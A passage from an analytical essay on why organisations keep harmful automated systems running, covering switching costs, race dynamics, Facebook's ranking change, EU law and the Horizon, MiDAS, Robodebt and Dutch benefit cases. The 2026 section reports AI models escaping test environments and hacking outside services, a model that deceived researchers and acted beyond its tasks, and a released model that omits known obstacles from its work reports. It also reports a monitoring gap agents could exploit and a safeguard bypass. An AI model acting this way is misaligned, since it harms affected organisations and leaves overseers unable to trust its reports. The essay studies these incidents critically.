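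Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy's experiments and evidence that Dvorak had been involved in the experiments. They also pointed to a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration in which typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. With further practice, typists who had stayed with QWERTY improved more than those who had switched.

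The replacement rule supports their doubts. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, any employer could have profited by retraining its own typists, whatever other offices did. Employers did not do so, which suggests that the savings were small or nonexistent, and a standard can survive for a century because it is good enough.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument weakens the keyboard example but does not refute Arthur's model. Their argument also holds only when whoever pays for the switch gets the benefit. Nobody makes a profit by sparing other people a harm, so a harmful system can survive even if replacing it would cost society little.

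### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to remove Claude from all its departments, leaving a rare record of how long it takes to replace an AI model. The order arose from a dispute over how the military could use Claude, not from any harm Claude had done. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that on 27 February President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and others like it six months. Claude had been running on classified networks for at least twenty months by then.

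The Pentagon missed the deadline by more than five weeks. On 5 October it told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter said that staff were still using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, said the delay showed that these systems are hard to remove once integrated.

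Accounts of the last months disagree. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier. The BBC's sources described Maven as one of the main ways staff used Claude, and one of them said that use had continued throughout the dispute. Neither side was neutral, since Michael was defending his department's decision and some of the other sources were contractors who work with the Pentagon on AI.

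The seven months are a poor measure of how hard Claude was to replace technically, because people had other reasons to delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order. Anthropic sued, and an appeals court did not uphold the Pentagon's ban until 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Military Times found that some staff were replacing Claude slowly because they were still using it to build workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping the two sides would settle. Anyone who expected the order to be reversed had good reason to wait, since moving early could mean paying to switch twice.

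The Pentagon also let units apply to keep Claude beyond six months for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to a memo described in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. The memo prioritised removing Claude from systems related to nuclear weapons and missile defence. This order is sensible because the Pentagon could not replace everything at once and a fault in those systems would do the most damage.

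The move took less time than some people had feared. Saunders had estimated 12 to 18 months for certification alone. The Pentagon moved faster partly because it had several suppliers to turn to. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in classified systems.

The effect on people's work is harder to judge. In March some staff were using Excel to do searches by hand that Claude had done for them, and a contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers. In September Michael said that people who used Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. If he was right, the loss was temporary. But if Claude had been giving dangerous advice on targets, staff could have kept receiving it for seven months after the president ordered Claude's removal.

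### Replacements that took only days

Civilian departments acted much faster. By 3 March the State Department was switching its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model, the Treasury was ending its use of Claude, and the health department had told staff to use ChatGPT or Gemini, according to The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). A chatbot that answers questions in its own window is relatively easy to replace because it has few connections to other software.

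The State Department's quick switch left staff with a less up-to-date chatbot. It replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* reports that, according to an internal document, the chatbot's information now ended in May 2024. Staff would have needed another source for anything more recent.

On 26 March a federal judge blocked the government-wide order, so civilian agencies were free to use Claude again. Their later use of it is therefore weak evidence that they could not stop using it. In October, however, the health department announced that it planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition because only Claude could meet its needs. This claim was odd because those needs included chat, drafting and summarising, which many models can do. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, says in FedScoop's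 *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* that the notice looked like an admission of dependence, and that the department seemed mainly to want to avoid the trouble of switching.

The health department had introduced Claude to its staff in December 2025, after Anthropic offered it to agencies for a dollar a year. A new agreement will charge agencies by usage, at a 40 per cent discount, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. A low opening price can draw in customers before their switching costs have grown, and the supplier can charge more afterwards. The cost of leaving limits how much it can charge, and in this case that cost may be modest.

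Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

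Anthropic's other widely available models kept running. In *Grounded*, aicentral reports that by the evening of the suspension, a program that called Fable 5 received an error message directing it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Many customers could presumably have continued by changing the model name in their software.

There is little evidence about how customers coped. Ashish Tandon, head of the Indian company Indusface, complained in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that a technology used by hundreds of millions of people had vanished within ninety minutes. This can hardly describe a model that had been available for three days. The user complaints in *Fable’s Return and Fallout* concern stricter safeguards and usage limits after the model came back, not work lost during the suspension. The episode suggests that people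 can do without a new model for a few weeks if a similar one is available. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when a company loses a model it has built on for two years.

Software developers can also make it technically easier to switch models. Many AI companies accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, and some services pass a request in one format to any of several models. If a program only sends text and reads the reply, changing the model may take an afternoon, plus time for testing. Complex agents are harder to move because they depend on how a particular model uses tools and responds to long instructions.

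Companies do seem willing to switch models for simple work. 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* describes data from the payments firm Ramp on spending by 70,000 American companies. Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's tools had stalled at 11 per cent. Companies kept the most expensive models for the hardest tasks and gave routine work to cheaper ones, including older Anthropic models and open models from China. The article is a second-hand account of the data, and some of these moves were between Anthropic models, which is easier than changing supplier.

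Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a customer can lose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A customer that had to give up a closed model could therefore switch to an open one that was only slightly less capable, and no supplier could withdraw a copy the customer already had. This makes a permanent switching cost less likely for the model itself, though the customer would still have to rebuild whatever depended on the old one.

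### Paying for a way out in advance

Switching costs are easiest to keep low before anyone knows a system is harmful, but spending money to do so is hardest to justify then. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong, rather than relying on better forecasts, which he did not think would solve the problem.

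Suppose the water company pays 1 million a year to keep a substitute ready, and this holds the switching cost at 20 million. If it discovers the waste after ten years, it can replace the system and gain 180 million, worth about 110 million at launch. Ten years of payments are worth 7.7 million at launch, so the preparation is worth paying for if the company thinks there is more than a 7 per cent chance that the system has a hidden fault of this kind.

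The European Union requires financial firms to prepare in this way. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank or insurer that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy, so that it can leave without disrupting its business or giving its customers a worse service. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house, and test and review the plan. The contract must also include a transition period during which the supplier continues the service.

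The law protects firms better against a supplier's bankruptcy than against hidden harm from an AI system. Firms will notice when a supplier goes bankrupt, but they may not notice that a system is doing harm if the flawed proxy used to judge it keeps improving. The harmful system may also keep making decisions about customers during the transition period. The exit rules cover only outside suppliers, so they don't require a bank to plan for replacing a model it built itself. If many banks left the same supplier at once, the alternatives might not have enough capacity for all of them.

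Even so, a tested plan could affect the decision to replace a system as well as the cost. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown of infrastructure if they know the damage will be manageable. Rehearsing the replacement likewise gives managers a rough idea of its cost, without which they may assume the worst and do nothing.

Michael drew a similar lesson from the Pentagon's experience. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, and the Pentagon now uses several. This is more expensive day to day because developers must make each important workflow run on more than one model, but they learn which parts depend on a particular model while they still have time to change them.

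## Why organisations keep harmful systems running

The Pentagon's staff replaced Claude because the president ordered it. Most organisations that run a harmful system receive no such order and have to decide for themselves whether to replace it. They may do nothing even when they know about the harm, have a substitute ready and can afford the change, because the harm falls on people other than those who would pay for the change.

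### Harm that falls on others

In the earlier example, a water company's faulty scheduling system did 200 million worth of harm, and the company bore all of it. Suppose instead that the company bears only 20 per cent, or 40 million, because most of the harm is flooded basements and dry taps in customers' homes. It then weighs that 40 million against a switching cost that starts at 20 million and grows by 30 per cent a year. The switching cost exceeds the company's share of the harm after about 2.6 years, compared with 8.8 years when the company bore all of it.

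In the six years between those dates, replacing the system would benefit the company and its customers overall but lose the company money. After five years, for example, the switching cost is 74 million. Replacement would then produce an overall gain of 126 million but leave the company 34 million worse off. The company would have a financial reason to replace the system only if it bore at least 37 per cent of the harm.

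Some operators also profit from the fault. If the bad schedule saves the water company 3 million a year in overtime, that saving is worth 60 million at the same discount rate of 5 per cent. This is more than the 40 million of harm the company bears, so the company would keep the system even if replacing it were free. Better evidence wouldn't change the decision, because the company has already counted its share of the harm.

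The share of the harm that falls on the company can grow. Customers can leave, sue or go to the newspapers, and a court that awards full compensation makes the company pay for all the harm. Managers may also care about their customers for reasons other than money. But customers can sue only if they know what harmed them and can prove it, which is easier with a flooded basement than with bad personal advice from a chatbot.

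### Competition

A company that takes the harm seriously may still keep the system running, because a rival would gain if the company stopped. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses only its safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

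Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if µ is at least *en*. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the risk it adds.

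Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
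| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because teams can see when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the next team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, because the second team could otherwise overtake it by taking fewer.

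However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent with public knowledge and 56 per cent with private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others, so going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent when µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5.

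The teams gain nothing overall by taking fewer precautions. In the five-team race with full enmity and no information, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning if they all choose the same safety level. They end up choosing a level of 0.4, which gives each team an expected value of 0.08. If they all chose complete safety, each could expect 0.20, but any team could then improve its chances by taking slightly fewer precautions. An agreement would therefore help every team, provided each could check that the others were keeping to it.

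Companies that run harmful systems differ somewhat from the teams in the model. Their competition has no single finish, so a company that cuts precautions this year can restore them next year. Some customers also prefer a supplier with a good safety record, which would make precautions an advantage. But every team in the model suffers the full harm of a disaster, and a company that bore only a fifth of it would have even less reason for caution than those teams do.

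### Divided responsibility

Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for stopping a system. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify AI harms to whole societies by who caused them, whether those people were acting together, and whether they meant to do harm. Their taxonomy has six types:

1. Diffusion of responsibility: many people created the technology, and none of them is mainly accountable for it.
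2. "Bigger than expected": the creators did not expect a large effect on society.
3. "Worse than expected": the creators expected a large effect, but not a substantial risk of harm.
4. Wilful indifference: the creators anticipated harm and allowed it as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.
5. Criminal weaponisation: criminals create AI to do harm.
6. State weaponisation: states use AI to do harm, for example in war.

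Their real example of diffused responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage.

Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story in which the harm continues. Scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about people from public data, and employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and each arrest leads it to rate similar people as a risk. Courts and regulators try to ban it on privacy grounds but struggle to make a case against the use of public information. An employer who stops using the algorithm barely weakens the cycle, and the scientists can't recall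 it now that they have given it away.

In one story of wilful indifference, a single company, X-corp, could stop the harm it causes. It uses automated tests to find changes that attract more users, and the tests favour changes that lead users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, which finds no fault because the testing system is too opaque to analyse and no regulation requires it to be analysable. X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

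In the story, X-corp could have built a system that auditors could understand, but it had a motive to keep the harm hidden, because the auditors might have ruled against it. Critch and Russell therefore want large technology companies to keep accounts of how they affect their users' well-being, and to be examined continually, as food and drug companies are.

A harm can move between these types. A product that does more harm than its makers expected becomes a case of wilful indifference if they learn of the harm and do nothing. It is also hard to say when an organisation has learned of a harm. Chin and colleagues point out that keeping control requires the goals of an organisation's parts to agree well enough with one another and with its overall goals. If one team has to reduce harm and another has to increase use, the first can know about a problem for years while the second controls the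 code that causes it.

### Facebook's ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the site's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, reported that the company also had a commercial worry, because people had been commenting and posting less during 2017. The article drew on documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied.

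The company needed a proxy for meaningful interaction, so it gave points to things it could count. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a post with 100 likes scored 100, while a post that started an argument and drew ten likes, ten angry reactions and ten substantial comments scored 360.

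Facebook's own researchers wrote that the company's approach to ranking posts had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", including politics and news, and that false, hostile and violent material was especially common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80 per cent. The ranking system did not resist correction, and engineers could change its weights at any time.

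The company adopted some fixes. Its ranking gave extra weight to posts likely to be reshared in long chains, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed that boost for civic and health content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other public content. In an internal memo, she reported that Zuckerberg didn't want to go that far, and that the company wouldn't launch the change if it significantly reduced meaningful social interaction, the proxy that had caused the problem.

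The angry reaction took longer to correct. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that Facebook lowered the reaction's weight in stages and did not reach zero until September 2020, although company researchers had confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. When the weight reached zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before.

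Facebook replied that divisions in society had been growing for decades before social media existed, and that a ranking change was not their source. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which was why the company had a team to track down such problems. In August 2021 the company had said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood of comments and shares when ranking political content. That October, Zuckerberg called it illogical to claim that Facebook promoted anger for profit because, he said, advertisers don't want their advertisements next to angry posts.

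Later experiments partly support the company. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta (then called Facebook), removed reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen American users for three months. The users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their political opinions did not measurably change (*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, 2023). However, the experiment was short, and Facebook had introduced other emergency measures around that year's election. An experiment on individual users also can't detect effects on what parties and newspapers publish.

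The evidence that Facebook knew about the fault and refused an easy fix is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how much harm the fault caused. The difficulty of changing the system explains little, since the fix was a change to a formula. Divided responsibility explains the researchers' frustration but not the final refusal, because the proposal reached one man with the authority to accept it. The best explanation is that much of the harm fell on the public, while the company expected the fix to hurt its own business by lowering engagement.

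### What AI developers did in 2026

AI developers face strong competitive pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had contained a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race model, in which a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

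Over the following months, however, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including the AI model host Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

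OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research. Its monitoring now uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also made pausing the default. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

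Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It too had found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

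These decisions count against the view that competition always keeps harmful systems running, because both companies lost time in a close race and no law had forced them to act. But most of the decisions followed incidents with obvious victims, who could complain, sue or alert the press. Such incidents make the developer bear a larger share of the harm and reveal what went wrong. A developer whose model gave slightly worse advice to millions of people would face much less pressure, and might not know about the harm.

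OpenAI's new monitors have a similar limit. They examine the models' activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. They would not flag a model that does permitted work badly, or one that pursues a poor proxy exactly as its developers told it to.

OpenAI's choice to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a decision about a quiet fault, because the company found the problems before any customer used the model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said it held the model back because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. A misleading work report is a quiet fault because a user who believes it has no reason to check.

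OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a security overhaul that included blocking internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market listing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety assessment of this model and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. The two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour on a page headed "Blocker Deception".

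OpenAI released a model with a known fault that is hard to notice, less than two months after holding another back partly for poor reporting. This may have been the right decision if omissions were rare and customers gained enough from the model in other ways. OpenAI also published the fault, which gives users a reason to check the model's reports. GPT-6.2 was compared with GPT-6 Astra, so it could still be an improvement on GPT-6.1. The release shows that OpenAI will accept a model that reports its work somewhat less honestly, even just after pausing training over more visible failures.

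The summer's incidents also prompted people to look for problems that nobody had reported. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outside reviewers can find unnoticed faults if a company lets them in, although the faults in this case concerned the systems'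 security and not their purpose.

### Influence over regulators

If a company won't remove a harmful system, a regulator can order it to. The company then has a reason to influence the regulator, and it is usually better placed to do so than the people it harms. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake.

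In the fifth year of the water company example, an order to replace the system would leave the company 34 million worse off. It could spend 5 million on lawyers and lobbyists to prevent the order and still be better off than if it had to comply. Its customers bear 160 million of the harm, but if there are a million of them, each loses only 160. Few would spend a week preparing evidence for a regulator to recover that much, and each would benefit from the order even if somebody else did the work.

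Critch and Russell compare AI with the oil and tobacco industries. People built the fossil fuel industry, but it is now very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many places. Critch and Russell think an AI industry could do the same much more quickly. Clarke notes that chief executives can also influence regulators through political donations.

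In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down promptly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models by size and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. Some academics and members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so it is unclear how much the three companies' opposition influenced the veto.

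Companies sometimes want regulation. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace AI development. A rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of stopping alone, as an agreement would for the teams in the race model. It can also protect established companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply, so support for regulation is not always a sign of concern about harm.

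### Legal duties to correct or withdraw

The European Union's AI Act creates duties to correct or withdraw AI systems. These duties depend on the kind of system and who is responsible for it.

| Who has to act | What the Act requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone supplying or using a banned kind of system | Stop | Since 2 February 2025, with some bans added later |
| Provider of a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, as appropriate | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
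| Organisation using a high-risk system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use, and inform the provider and the authorities | The same two dates |
| Provider of a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6.2 | Restrict, withdraw or recall it if the European Commission demands this | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but lawmakers postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). More than forty chief executives of European companies had asked for a two-year delay in July 2025. Their request may have helped, but the Commission's main reason for proposing the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

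The duty on providers addresses divided responsibility because the provider must act without waiting for a court to settle who was to blame. It also changes the replacement calculation, because a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the water company's system were high-risk and its losses were in euros, replacement in the fifth year would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded 34 million. The maximum fine reaches that level only if the company's turnover is above about 1.1 billion. National authorities can also order the system's withdrawal, which would matter more than the fine to a smaller company.

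The duties depend on somebody noticing a problem, because a provider must act when it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system breaks the rules. Providers of high-risk systems will have to collect data on how their systems perform after sale, but the flawed proxies may shape what they choose to collect. A system can also meet every requirement and still do harm. The Act lets authorities demand action in that case, but only after they find that the system endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another protected public interest.

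Facebook's ranking system would not be high-risk under the Act. The European Parliament wanted to classify the recommendation systems of very large platforms as high-risk in 2023, but the final law left them out. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, has required such platforms since August 2023 to assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society, if necessary by changing how they rank content. If it had applied in 2020, Facebook would have had to consider this legal duty as well as engagement when deciding on Stepanov's proposal.

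If a provider puts a system on the market before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, those duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly or the system is intended for use by public authorities. A company that redesigns an old system to remove a fault could therefore take on duties it would have avoided by leaving the fault in place.

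## Four harmful automated systems and how they were stopped

For years, public bodies ran automated systems that wrongly accused thousands of people. Four well-documented examples are the British Post Office's Horizon accounts, Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefit checks and Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system. None of these systems could resist correction. Horizon and MiDAS were ordinary software, Robodebt automated a fixed rule, and only the Dutch checks used machine learning, for one part of the work. The four cases are therefore good evidence of how organisations behave when a system they rely on is wrong, though they show little about how AI systems behave.

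### Horizon's missing money

Postmasters run most British post offices under contract and record their transactions in a system called Horizon. The Post Office held them liable for money missing from their branches. According to the public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), the Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999. Some staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, had already found that Horizon could show losses or gains that were not real.

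The Post Office assumed, or claimed to assume, that Horizon's figures were always right. It used those figures to prosecute postmasters in England and Wales from 2000 until autumn 2013, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued to do so for some years longer. From April 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Postmasters could rarely produce such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

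Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Williams is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version could make such errors. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, entered an £8,000 cash delivery, and Horizon recorded it four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. That October, a campaigner wrote to the Post Office's chief executive about the fault. The trade magazine Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office was then still telling MPs and journalists that Horizon had no bugs.

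The magazine also missed a chance to report the problem in 2004, when the postmaster Alan Bates wrote to it about unexplained shortfalls. It published nothing until another postmaster, Lee Castleton, told a similar story in 2008, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained everything you need to know*. Its article in May 2009 described seven cases, and postmasters formed a campaign group the same year. About 555 of them later sued. The Post Office spent £100 million of public money on its defence, as Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses* reports, and lost the main arguments in two High Court judgments in 2019.

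Winning the case repaired little of the damage. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it and left them about £20,000 each. Most of the convictions stood until 2024, when Parliament quashed them together, a few months after a television drama about Bates had made the scandal a national issue. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had settled 87 per cent of claims and paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 people, an average of up to £124,000 each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) gave a total of £1,666 million, so the total was still rising by about £30 million a month.

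Nobody has yet stood trial over the Horizon scandal. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and that police are now focusing on 15 suspects. Earlier in 2026, police said they would need until late 2027 or early 2028 to prepare their files for prosecutors.

### One mistake in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. Benefits depended on what a person earned each week, but employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could estimate weekly earnings by spreading those wages evenly. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages came to $500 a week, including weeks in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing.

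MiDAS then sent the claimant questions, often to an online account she no longer used. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without human review. The state demanded the benefit back with interest, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

The state reviewed these findings and concluded that 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by software alone were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. At the 85 per cent error rate, someone who properly checked three automated findings at random would have had a 99.7 per cent chance of discovering at least one mistake.

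Claimants were protesting the findings by late 2014. Lawyers and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the agency ended the automatic findings that August. The state refunded about $21 million by 2017 but fought claims for damages until Michigan's Supreme Court allowed them in 2022. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024.

In July 2015, a month before Michigan stopped, Australia began a pilot of the scheme later known as Robodebt. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. People whose earnings varied appeared to have under-reported them and had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. At its height, the automated scheme began about 20,000 cases a week, about as many as staff had previously examined in a year.

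The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that reached the cabinet left out this warning. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and few outsiders heard of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The commission also found that officials had misled the ombudsman, and that ministers then used the ombudsman's 2017 report to defend the scheme.

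Two women represented by a legal aid service took the government to court in 2019. That November, the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone and, eight days later, conceded that one of the women's debts was unlawful. The judge in a later class action found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund what it had collected and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, bringing total compensation to about A$1,400 per person.

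### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch tax authority gives parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents pay part of the cost themselves. Under a rule that the authority applied to benefits from 2005 onwards, parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share lost the entire benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000.

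In 2013, after news of benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, politicians demanded a tougher approach. The authority stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. It also began using a machine learning model, trained on past cases, to score applications for risk and choose which ones officials should check. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used Dutch citizenship as an indicator, and judged this discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials who checked a high-scoring application had no information about why the model had selected it.

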